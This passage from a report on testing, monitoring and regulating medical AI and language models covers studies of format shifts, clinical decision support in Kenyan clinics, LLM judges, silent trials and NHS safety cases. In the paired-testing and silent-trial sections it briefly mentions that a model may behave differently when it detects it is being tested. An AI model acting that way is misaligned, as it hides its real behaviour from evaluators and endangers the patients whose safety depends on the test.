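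Compressing Llama-3.1-70B to 8-bit numbers affected its accuracy much more than changes in wording did, cutting it from 95.3% to 65.1%. Compressing it further, to 4 bits, with another method reduced accuracy only to 92.1%. A hospital that installs a compressed version to save money should not rely on the original model's test results.

### When a hospital replaces its record system

A hospital that changes its record software provides a natural experiment, because it treats broadly the same kinds of patients before and after. In 2019 Nestor and colleagues studied a Boston hospital that had switched in 2008 to software with different internal codes for many of the same measurements. They trained models on older records to predict which intensive care patients would die, then tested the models on later records. One model's AUROC fell by 0.29 around the time of the switch.

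Grouping the codes by meaning, so that every code for heart rate counted as heart rate, reduced the fall in AUROC to 0.06. Both versions of the model were tested on the same patients in the same years, so case mix cannot explain why the results differ. Most of the original fall must have come from the codes used to label the data.

A language model that reads "heart rate" in words would probably handle such a change better, but one that receives only internal codes, or uses them to search, could fail in the same way.

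### The Epic sepsis model

People often cite Epic's alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as proof that medical AI fails on real data. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested the alarm on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the hospital's threshold, the alarm flagged 18% of stays but detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

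Input format does not obviously explain the score. Michigan used Epic's own record system, so the data arrived in roughly the format Epic built the model for. Staff at different hospitals fill in the same fields differently, but the study did not isolate the effect of those differences. The researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which could lower the score without any change in the input.

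Case mix explains part of the low precision, because sepsis occurred in only 7% of stays. At a hospital where the rate was 20%, about a third of the alarms would have been correct with the same sensitivity and specificity. A higher rate alone would not have improved the sensitivity of 33%, although a different mix of sepsis patients might have changed it. In 2023 Lyons and colleagues found that the model's accuracy varied among nine hospitals in one network and was lower where patients had more sepsis, cancer and other illness. Hospitals in one network probably record data in similar ways, so these differences point towards case mix.

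### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The most extensive evidence from live use of a language model comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reads what the clinician types into the patient's record and warns of possible mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree.

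In the first version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The physicians found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final record. The tool also removed all of the risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 cases, about as many as it endangered.

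The model invented content in 50 records, mostly by expanding abbreviations wrongly or confusing drug names. These errors depend heavily on format, so a test that spells out every term would miss them.

Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 random cases from the first version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could rate. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of that result would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards, or the tool or the cases must have changed in between. A harm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the graders counted as harmful.

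The second version used GPT-4o and ran automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the record. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied it in 39,849 visits, although the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. In this quality-improvement study, Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of 5,666 records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and Penda's safety reports contained no case of harm caused by the tool's advice.

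The raters saw only the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings without improving care to the same extent. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and this difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

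*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured outcomes for 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic contributing 329 patients to the AI group but only 24 to the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have helped a little, but the trial does not establish a benefit because the interval includes no effect.

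Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most urgent warnings and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This 4.2% rate does not show an improvement on the earlier 7.8%, because the tool version, sample and rating scale all differed.

Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events in the trial to AI Consult. With no such event among the 4,693 analysed patients in the AI group, the 3/n rule still allows a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day, so that rate would mean roughly one serious event every two days. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

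These findings come from one record system, for which Penda adapted the tool. Early versions gave too many warnings about missing details of the patient's history, so staff relaxed the threshold. In testing, dismissing one alert made the tool check notes that the clinician was still writing, which set off further unsuitable alerts. A vignette test would be unlikely to reveal that problem, because the model receives a complete vignette. Some clinicians also wrote up visits after sending the patient to the pharmacy, so even correct advice could come too late.

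The Kenyan studies are good evidence that clinicians at Penda can use AI Consult without frequent serious harm. They cannot show whether a vignette test would have predicted this, since none of them compared the two formats. They also don't show how the tool would perform with another clinic's records, or without a clinician to reject bad advice.

### What clinicians ask a record-search system

Most tests of language models on records use short questions with one right answer. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied what clinicians ask Scout, a system at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina that searches a patient's record and links each claim to its source. Over 11 months, 2,635 users gave it 80,465 tasks.

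| What the user wanted | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Summarise or combine information | 40.4% |
| Find one or a few facts | 15.9% |
| Draft or rewrite a document | 15.7% |
| Judge or calculate something | 14.7% |
| Fill in a set of predefined fields | 10.9% |
| Unclear | 2.5% |

The Finnish questions and most FHIR-AgentBench questions resemble two tasks, finding facts and filling in fields, that together made up 27% of Scout's use. Summaries were more common and are harder to grade because a grader has to decide which missing facts mattered.

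Scout's input also changed during the study. In May 2026, 31.7% of tasks searched the patient's entire history. To reduce costs, Duke then replaced that option with a two-year window, although users could still enter earlier dates by hand. A task typically cost $1.51 with the full history and $0.13 with a 30-day window. The new default will miss a dangerous drug reaction mentioned only in a three-year-old note, and a safety test that used the full history would not cover this failure.

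The paper describes two defects in detail. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers familiar with how doctors write such instructions noticed the errors. Duke then instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses. In May, testers found that a search could fail partway through and leave Scout to answer without evidence, so Duke moved the evidence check to just before the final answer.

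Duke's staff caught the dose error before it reached any patient's chart. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have a complete series of incidents and did not establish Scout's effect on safety.

### How often anyone measures patient outcomes

Trials like the one in Kenya are rare. Lunde (2026) examined the 1,357 AI medical devices that US regulators had cleared or approved by December 2025 and could link only 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had been tested on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

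The count may miss trials that were never registered or that used another name for the device. It also covers only products that US regulators treat as medical devices, so it is weak evidence about general chatbots. Even if ten times as many devices had outcome data as the count found, they would still be only about 2% of the total. For nearly all these products, hospitals have to infer the effect on patients from accuracy in whatever format the manufacturer tested.

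### Incidents traced to codes and units

Some of the best-documented failures come from older software. In 2016 Wright and colleagues described an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug. The hospital changed its internal code for amiodarone in 2009, but nobody updated the alert. It gradually stopped appearing for new patients, and nobody noticed for years. The researchers also surveyed 29 hospital information officers, and 27 had seen at least one malfunction in their own decision-support software.

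Mistakes with units have also harmed patients. In 2013 a doctor in San Francisco meant to order 160 mg of an antibiotic for a teenager, but the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The software multiplied the dose by the patient's weight, and he took 38½ tablets instead of one. He had a seizure but survived. The doctor and a pharmacist had both dismissed the system's overdose warning, probably because they saw so many warnings.

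Investigators could explain these cases because they had access to the software's settings and history. Public reports about AI devices usually contain much less information. In 2023 Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 safety reports to the US regulator about devices that use machine learning, and found that about four in five involved a problem with the input data. This broad category includes ordinary faults in taking a scan. In 2024 Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 might be related to the AI. Another 148, or about a third, contained too little information to tell.

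Even published studies can leave a format change unexplained. Korom and colleagues mention in a footnote that the structured field for the patient's main complaint was missing from records after 9 April 2025. They left the later visits out of their analysis of history-taking. They do not say in the footnote why the field was missing or whether AI Consult was still receiving it.

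## Methods for testing and monitoring in the live format

A field that disappears from a record, as one did in Kenya, can change a model's advice without causing an error message. Hospitals and developers have several ways to find such problems before they reach patients, or soon afterwards. It makes sense to start with the methods that take the least work, because a fault that someone could have found in an afternoon of reading may spoil months of live data.

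### Listing what a test assumes

Raman and colleagues want benchmark designers to publish a BenchmarkCard, a short form that lists what the benchmark assumes about live use. The designers fill it in once, and each hospital or developer then notes which assumptions hold in its own setting. The table is a shortened version of their example, which covers Bean and colleagues' test of models on complete scenarios. Their example has no question about input format, so the last row adds one.

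| Question | Answer for the benchmark | Does it hold when patients use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Seven physicians wrote or reviewed them | No, patients write their own messages |
| Are the cases complete? | Yes | Partly, since patients may omit or misreport things |
| Is there a conversation? | No, one message only | No, there are several turns |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the patient decides |
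| What outcome counts? | A correct diagnosis or action | No, the result also depends on what the patient does |
| In what format does the information arrive? | Edited prose | No, it arrives as typed messages, sometimes with a connected record |

A hospital can probably fill in the last column in a few hours, and doing so can stop it from relying on a test that doesn't resemble its own use. "Structured data" would be too vague for the last row. The hospital should list which types of FHIR entry its export includes, how far back they go, and whether units and readable names come with the codes. A card can't reveal an assumption that nobody thought of, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the cards.

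The card is the starting point for what they call staged evaluation:

1. Compare the card with the planned use.
2. Collect data for testing the task assumptions, such as a sample of real messages.
3. Measure how far performance drops under the live conditions, and fix the large drops.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by their importance and by how much evidence already exists.
5. Test the most important ones in behavioural studies or randomised trials.

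Tests of input format belong in steps 2 and 3, so that a hospital would discover a faulty export before paying for a trial. Raman and colleagues leave practitioners to decide when a remaining drop in performance is small enough to move on. A hospital should set that limit before it sees the results, for harmful outputs as well as for average accuracy.

Making an assumption true is sometimes easier than testing it. For example, Raman and colleagues suggest reminding patients to follow the advice. A hospital could similarly change its export format to match the one used in the test.

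### Paired tests through the live software

A paired format test should use the same software that will prepare the live inputs, including parts that seem unimportant. For example, chat models usually receive the developer's instructions in one message and the user's text in another, but some models accept only a single message. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, had a small Llama model edit hospital admission notes and return them as JSON. With separate messages, 12 of 700 first attempts were unreadable, compared with 55 of 700 when the same instructions were placed at the start of the user's message. A tester who copied only the wording of the instructions into a different setup could easily have missed this difference.

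A hospital could run the test as follows:

1. Fix the versions of the model, the instructions and the export software. Write down what counts as the same recommendation.
2. Draw a random sample of live patients. Add extra emergencies, and report them separately.
3. For each patient, have a clinician verify a list of the facts that matter, such as current drugs, allergies, and key results with their units and dates.
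4. Write the test version from this list. Produce the live version by running the real export.
5. Check both versions against the list, and record every fact that the conversion lost, added or changed.
6. Run the system on both versions. Run it a second time on one of them to measure random variation.
7. Compare the recommended actions, and send every pair that differs to clinicians. They should judge both outputs against the verified facts, without knowing which format produced which.
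8. Change one fact that ought to alter the answer, and check in both formats that it does.

Patients whose facts did not come through step 5 intact should stay in the main analysis, because the live system will receive the same faulty text. A second analysis without them would show how much of the problem comes from layout alone.

Step 8 is necessary because a system can pass the other steps by ignoring its input. If it told everyone to go to the emergency department, its recommendations would match in every pair. For the patient with high potassium, testers could change the result from 6.7 to 4.7, and the system should then stop recommending urgent treatment for high potassium. If such changes altered the advice for 95 of 100 vignettes but only 60 of 100 exports, the system would be missing facts in the exports.

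The comparison in step 7 should cover treatment as well as diagnosis. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, gave three open models six invented emergency cases with small changes to the prompt, such as a more polite or urgent tone. The models assigned probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions, and the action probabilities always shifted more on average than the diagnosis probabilities. By the end of the cases, the most probable action differed from the one under the neutral prompt in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and its background instructions. These figures probably overstate the clinical effect. A patient may need both oxygen and antibiotics, so a change in which one the model ranks first doesn't necessarily change the treatment. Some of the switches may also have been random.

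Most of the work is in step 3. At 15 minutes per patient, verifying the facts for 300 patients would take 75 hours. The hospital can reuse the list when the export changes if it keeps a copy of the original records. The test will still miss any error that affects both versions, and its results may be misleading if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Planting faults in records

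A sample of 300 patients' records may not contain an uncommon fault. Testers can create one by copying a correct record and damaging the copy, a method software engineers call fault injection. Three faults are particularly relevant to health records.

A blood glucose of 30 mmol/L is very high and may require insulin, while 30 mg/dL is dangerously low and requires sugar immediately. If the unit is missing and the rest of the record doesn't make it clear, the system should ask for the unit or hand the case to a person.

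Testers should include records that wrongly list a stopped drug as active, some with a clue that it was stopped and some without. For example, if the record shows no furosemide refill for 16 months, a good system should question whether the patient still takes it. Without a clue, the system can at most ask the patient to confirm the drug list before giving advice that depends on it.

Software often shortens a long record to fit a model's input limit. A cut in the middle of an entry is easy to spot, but a cut between entries leaves text that looks complete, so the system can detect it only if the software also sends a count, such as "100 of 340 entries".

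Testers should also run the undamaged copies, to see how often the system raises a concern when nothing is wrong. Once written, the program can damage thousands of records with little extra work. The results cover only the faults that somebody thought of. They show how a system responds to a fault but not how often that fault occurs in live use, so testers can't calculate a live harm rate from them.

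### Using AI judges to grade the results

Clinicians cannot grade thousands of damaged records, so developers increasingly use another language model to do it. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested such judges by fault injection. The tasks took place in a simulated FHIR record system and included looking up a laboratory result and ordering a drug if the result was low. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs, then made 416 copies with one planted fault each and 60 with harmless edits. Six open models judged all 669 runs under eight sets of conditions, giving 32,112 verdicts.

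The judges wrongly flagged fewer correct runs when they saw more evidence. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. Adding the system's actions helped, but the judges still flagged around 40% of correct runs. When they could also see what the record system had returned, they flagged only 7%.

The next table gives the percentage of faults detected when the judges received the full run. The benchmark's own grader mostly compares results with reference answers, which a hospital would not have for live patients. The rule checker tests for specific errors, such as an order placed without the required blood test.

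| Planted fault | Benchmark's grader | Rule checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 100 | 30 | 99 | 100 |
| Required blood test skipped | 0 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 100 | 70 | 49 | 35 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| All eight types | 91 | 71 | 84 | 87 |

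Together, the rule checker and the majority of judges detected 97% of the faults. We can infer little about false alarms from that figure, because the only correct runs Ghafouri selected were ones that had already passed the checker. False alarms matter a lot when faults are rare. If 1% of runs contained a fault, three quarters of the best judge's warnings would be false.

The judges did worst on values that contradict the record, the category that matters most for testing how a system reads its input. Ghafouri reviewed 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the judge had noticed the contradiction but still called the run safe. Medical training did not help MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, which missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses while the other five judges missed none.

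A judge may depend on input format, as the system under test does. Reordering fields or adding a zero to the end of a number made little difference in this study, but Ghafouri did not convert the records to another layout. Showing the judges the system's written reasoning made them worse at detecting values that contradicted the record. Before relying on a judge, a hospital should therefore plant faults in its own export and check which ones the judge finds. Stronger models than these six may well do better, but omissions need particular attention because, in work by Fox and colleagues that Ghafouri cites, judges of AI-written notes detected added or altered content but did little better than chance on missing content.

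### Narrowing what the system accepts

Instead of making a system cope with every format, a developer can limit what reaches it. The developer chooses one serialisation, tests it thoroughly and blocks everything else. Ordinary software then checks each record before the model sees it:

- Every measurement has a unit from an approved list.
- Values fall within a possible range, so that a potassium of 67 stops the process.
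- Required fields are present. "No known allergies" passes, but an empty allergy field does not.
- The newest results and the last review of the drug list are recent enough.
- The number of entries sent matches the number selected from the record.

These checks take little effort to run, and it is easy to see when one fails. They won't catch a false value that looks normal, such as furosemide marked active in a drug list that someone reviewed last week without asking the patient.

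When a check fails, the system has to refuse or hand the patient to a person, so fewer patients get its advice. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 records pass the checks and the system gives unsafe advice for 2% of them, or 18 patients. It would give unsafe advice for 20 of the other 100. Refusing those 100 lowers the rate of unsafe advice among answered cases from 3.8% to 2%. If staff see the refused patients quickly and only five come to harm through delay or error, the total number of patients given unsafe advice or harmed after a refusal falls from 38 to 23. If nobody follows up on the referrals and 25 come to harm, that total rises to 43, although the system's rate of unsafe advice is still 2%.

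The refused patients may also be sicker than average, since people who take many drugs and have long medical histories have more entries that can fail a check. The experience of the Thai eye clinics suggests that developers should report what happens to these patients.

Output that another program will read needs checks on its content as well as its format. Developers can force a model to produce valid JSON with the right fields, which is called schema enforcement. In Yang and colleagues' study of admission notes, this removed every formatting failure, including those of a Mistral model that had failed on about a fifth of the notes even after a retry. But the three models' edited notes still typically kept only 33% to 70% of the numbers in the originals. A program that checked only the format would have accepted all of these notes, though some of the lost numbers may have been unimportant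 and the models were small.

Valid output can also contradict itself. By the end of Harada's cases, Gemma 3 always returned valid JSON, but the action it named as its first choice matched the one it had given the highest probability only about 40% of the time. Programs that read different fields could therefore act differently. Up to 40% of the gpt-oss model's outputs were invalid, but few of the rest contradicted themselves. These invalid outputs are safer if a person deals with them, because the software can detect them immediately.

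### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the system on live data while hiding the outputs from the people giving care. This can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one such trial of a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones need surgery. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, where it flagged all 523 kidneys.

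The researchers first suspected a change in case mix, because the new patients were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.84 on the same kidneys, without using age or side, but the specificity at the chosen threshold was still only 26%. Retraining the model on both sets of images raised the specificity to 52% in a second silent trial.

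Another advantage of silent trials over paired tests is that they use ordinary live inputs, so a model has no signs of testing to react to. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation in which a hospital trust first ran its system silently, then used the findings to configure the system and prepare its safety case.

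Silent trials mainly require time and the work of finding out what happened to each patient. Many trials seem to skip much of that work. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 studies and found that nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked outputs against the clinical facts on site. No formal guidelines exist yet, but according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), an international project called CANAIRI is developing some.

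A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would have followed the system's advice, or how a patient would have answered a chatbot's questions. For systems that directly influence what users do, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited launch with stopping rules.

### Monitoring after launch

Once a system is in use, the hospital can monitor its inputs, its outputs and patient outcomes. Patient outcomes are the most informative, but they arrive late and can mislead. A correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of what happens to medical AI after development, and few of them monitored a system in live use. The review classed its studies of language models as tests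 before launch, so they can't show how well monitoring works for those models.

Input monitors track measures such as the share of missing values, average potassium or record length, while output monitors track measures such as how often the system recommends emergency care. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several methods of both kinds, including the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up small deviations over time.

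Suppose that a system normally flags 30 of 1,000 patients a day, and an export change raises this to 36. Random variation from day to day is about 5 patients, so an alarm that goes off above 46 would take nearly a month, on average, to notice. A CUSUM can use the rule

> new total = max(0, old total + today's flags − 33)

and raise an alarm when the total reaches 27. After the change, the total grows by an average of 3 a day, so the alarm goes off after about ten days. A lower limit would be faster but would cause more false alarms.

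*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds, but performance declined in all four. For a system that predicted deterioration on hospital wards, the AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are correctly spread and lower when they are too extreme, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and later to 0.71.

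Missing inputs and delayed data were more closely associated with worsening calibration than changes in patients' age or sex. The hospital could see missing and delayed data immediately, but it had to wait one to three days for outcomes for the ward system and up to eight weeks for another. Kopanitsa concludes that missing and late data can give early warning. That seems plausible, but the study measured associations afterwards and did not test how often such a warning would have been right.

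An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, with a plan for returning to an earlier version. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends reassessing a performance claim whenever the mapping from source data to model inputs changes. For a language model, that means repeating the paired test after each export change, even if monitoring has detected no problem.

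### Changes that keep every value plausible

Suppose an update makes the export send each patient's second-latest potassium result instead of the latest. Every number is still a real result with the right unit. Across thousands of patients, the average, the range and the share of missing values barely change, so the input monitors don't detect the error. A patient whose latest result is 6.7 now appears to have a potassium of 4.9. An output monitor might detect a drop in urgent recommendations, but only if enough patients were affected.

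Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a monitor on records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor compared patterns in a model's predictions, so it didn't need data on patients' outcomes. It detected changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests at one hospital, which doctors use when they suspect heart failure or blood clots. It did not detect an upgrade at two hospitals to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. Subasri and colleagues do not report that the upgrade harmed the model's performance, so an alert may not have been needed. When the monitor gives no alert, however, a hospital cannot tell from that alone whether a change was harmless or the monitor missed a harmful one.

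The best protection against plausible errors is to compare the model's input with a known answer. A hospital can keep a few invented patients in its record system and send them through the live software every day. If one has a potassium of 4.9 followed by 6.7, and the exported text gives 4.9 as the latest result, an automatic check can report the fault the same day. This costs little, but it covers only the kinds of data the invented patients have.

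Staff can also compare a random sample of real exports with the original records each week. A sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one affected record if a fault affects 10% of records, but only a 26% chance if it affects 1%. Neither method will detect errors in the original records, so someone still has to ask patients which drugs they take.

### Whether anyone can test every format

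One objection to these methods is that no one can test every form in which patient information might arrive. Data from Scout, Duke's record-search system, support this objection. Yeh and colleagues counted 46,485 distinct prompts among its 80,465 tasks. If each task had one prompt, 58% of tasks used a prompt that nobody had used before.

But a hospital has much more control over the rest of the input than over the user's question. If its export program has three settings for how far back to search and its departments use four templates for notes, the hospital can test all 12 combinations and block any others. It can also test requests that people reuse, such as the 752 tasks that Scout's users saved. The free text inside a template will still vary, and software updates will create new combinations, so the hospital has to keep testing. But the list of formats is finite, and the hospital decides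 when it changes.

That reply is much weaker for an open chatbot, because people can type in any style, paste half a discharge letter or upload a photo of a pill box. A developer can sample real messages and test the most common formats, but rare formats still matter when so many people use a chatbot. If only 1% of the people who ask ChatGPT health questions used a format, that would be about 3 million people a week.

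The developer could convert every message to a standard form first, but rewriting can remove useful information. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models mentioned fewer dangerous diagnoses after another model tidied the patients' messages, although the change in the final question may have caused this. It may be safer to keep the original message and have the chatbot confirm the few facts its advice depends on, such as the drug, the dose and the unit. Patients will not always know the answers. In an emergency, the chatbot should tell them to get help before asking any questions.

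## Safety cases, standards and regulation

Paired tests, silent trials and monitoring each give a hospital part of the evidence it needs before relying on a system. A safety case combines that evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power and air traffic control already require safety cases.

### How a safety case works

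A safety case breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a test result or a document to support it. It includes an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the main one, and it lists the conditions under which the main claim holds, such as the kind of patient and the software version.

To use a 1% harm rate on vignettes as evidence in a safety case for exported records, someone would have to argue that the vignettes resemble the exports closely enough, and a reviewer could reject that argument.

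Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a method from the University of York called AMLAS. It has six stages:

1. Describe the system and its setting, and decide what the AI component must do to be safe.
2. Turn those needs into measurable requirements for the model.
3. Show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
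4. Record how the developers built the model and why they chose it.
5. Test the model on data that the developers did not use.
6. Check that the model is still safe once installed, and keep monitoring it.

Input format matters most in stages 2 and 6. In stage 2, the team lists how the inputs may vary and requires the model to perform well across that range. The paper's example is a stop-sign detector, which must work despite rain, fog, glare and damaged signs. For a system that reads health records, the list might include missing units, local codes and outdated prescriptions.

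In stage 6, the team records its assumptions about the live system and checks them. In the stop sign example, the car needs a compressed version of the model, so the team repeats the tests on the car's own computer. This is necessary because compression can make a model less accurate. In the Finnish record study, one form of compression cut a model's accuracy by 30 points.

AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, not for large language models. A hospital that uses a commercial language model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has little evidence for stages 3 and 4. Its safety case has to rely more on tests of the finished system.

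### A safety case for medication reviews

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to review patients' drugs from coded records. Its main claim might be:

> For adults at our clinics who take five or more drugs, the tool gives harmful advice in no more than 1% of reviews, and a pharmacist checks the advice before anyone acts on it. This applies only to version 4 of the FHIR export from our current record system, with the model and instructions we tested in March 2026.

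The table shows the smaller claims, with invented evidence.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows the main ways the tool could cause harm | Pharmacists, doctors and engineers wrote a list of hazards together | An incident of a kind not on the list |
| The export includes the facts that matter | Staff compared 300 exports with verified lists of drugs, allergies and results, and found no dangerous gaps | A new record system, export version or set of codes |
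| The tool's advice on these exports is safe enough | Clinicians graded its advice on 500 live exports and found one harmful answer | A new model, new instructions, a new export or different patients |
| The software blocks other formats | Testers sent 200 records in other formats, and the software refused them all | A new data feed that bypasses the check |
| Pharmacists catch most remaining errors | Pharmacists found 46 of the 50 errors that testers had planted in practice cases | Heavier workloads or much shorter reviews |
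| Staff would notice a fault and stop the tool | Invented patients go through the export every day, and a named manager can switch the tool off | Missed checks, or nobody on duty with that authority |

One harmful answer in 500 gives an upper limit of 0.95% with 95% confidence, so the result narrowly supports the 1% claim. Two harmful answers would have raised the limit to about 1.3%. As with emergencies, the hospital would need a separate test for patients with severe drug allergies.

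The hospital's claim sets the 1% limit on the tool's own advice and treats the pharmacists as extra protection. The pharmacists missed 4 of the 50 planted errors, or 8%, which suggests that harmful advice would get past them in less than 0.1% of reviews. The true rate could be higher, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and people often check less carefully once they trust a tool. Participants in workshops run by the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, raised this concern, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

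If the hospital replaces its record system, the main claim no longer covers any of its patients. The tool may still be safe, but the hospital has lost its evidence that it is. The list of hazards and the pharmacists' results are probably still useful. The hospital has to repeat the work on the export, the advice, the format check and the daily test patients, and it can run the tool silently in the meantime.

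Smaller changes are harder to handle. Drug code lists change often, and a safety case that lapsed with every new code would be useless. The hospital could state in advance that it may add codes if the daily test patients' records still come through correctly, but that any change to the structure of the export requires new paired tests.

A safety case can also become paperwork that justifies a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. Someone who doesn't benefit from the tool's approval should therefore try to refute each step. Even a careful case will miss some hazards. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate cancer tool that could correctly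 detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the team identified only after the tool was in use.

### What the NHS asks of makers and hospitals

In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. A manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The documents include a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. A hospital must assess and manage the risks of using the software in its own setting.

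For the medication tool, the manufacturer's case would list the export formats it had tested, and the hospital's case would cover its own export and the pharmacists' checks. Both are needed because the manufacturer doesn't know how often the hospital updates its drug lists, and the hospital doesn't know when the manufacturer plans to change the model. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, which adapts AMLAS to healthcare, advises the manufacturer and hospital to agree on who will monitor the model and who will manage changes. It also recommends asking for clear evidence from any manufacturer that offers to monitor safety without the hospital's input.

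Official sources differ on the legal force of the standards. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* states that the standards are legally required. The review page states more precisely that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which in English law generally means that they must consider a standard and have a good reason for departing from it. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both care organisations and IT suppliers.

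The current versions of the standards date from 2018. Focus groups for the review wanted them to be mandatory and identified AI as a major gap. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

### How device law treats input format

Medical device law mainly regulates the manufacturer's product. A manufacturer that adds support for a new export format has changed its device, but when a hospital changes its record system, the device may stay the same even though its input is different. None of the main US, EU or UK device laws appears to have a specific rule about the format of health records, so format changes fall under more general duties.

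| Text | Binding or advisory | Date or stage |
|---|---|---|
| US device law and FDA regulations | Binding | In force |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Advisory | Final, January 2026 |
| FDA guidance on planned changes to AI devices | Advisory | Final, December 2024 |
| FDA guidance on the life cycle of AI devices | Advisory | Draft published January 2025 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | In force, applies since May 2021 |
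| EU AI Act duties for AI in medical devices | Binding once they apply | August 2027 in the original Act |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Binding | In force, with new monitoring rules since June 2025 |
| UK draft rules on planned changes | Binding if adopted | Expected to take effect in June 2027 |
| MHRA's AI Airlock reports | Neither law nor formal guidance | Published 2025 and 2026 |

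### United States

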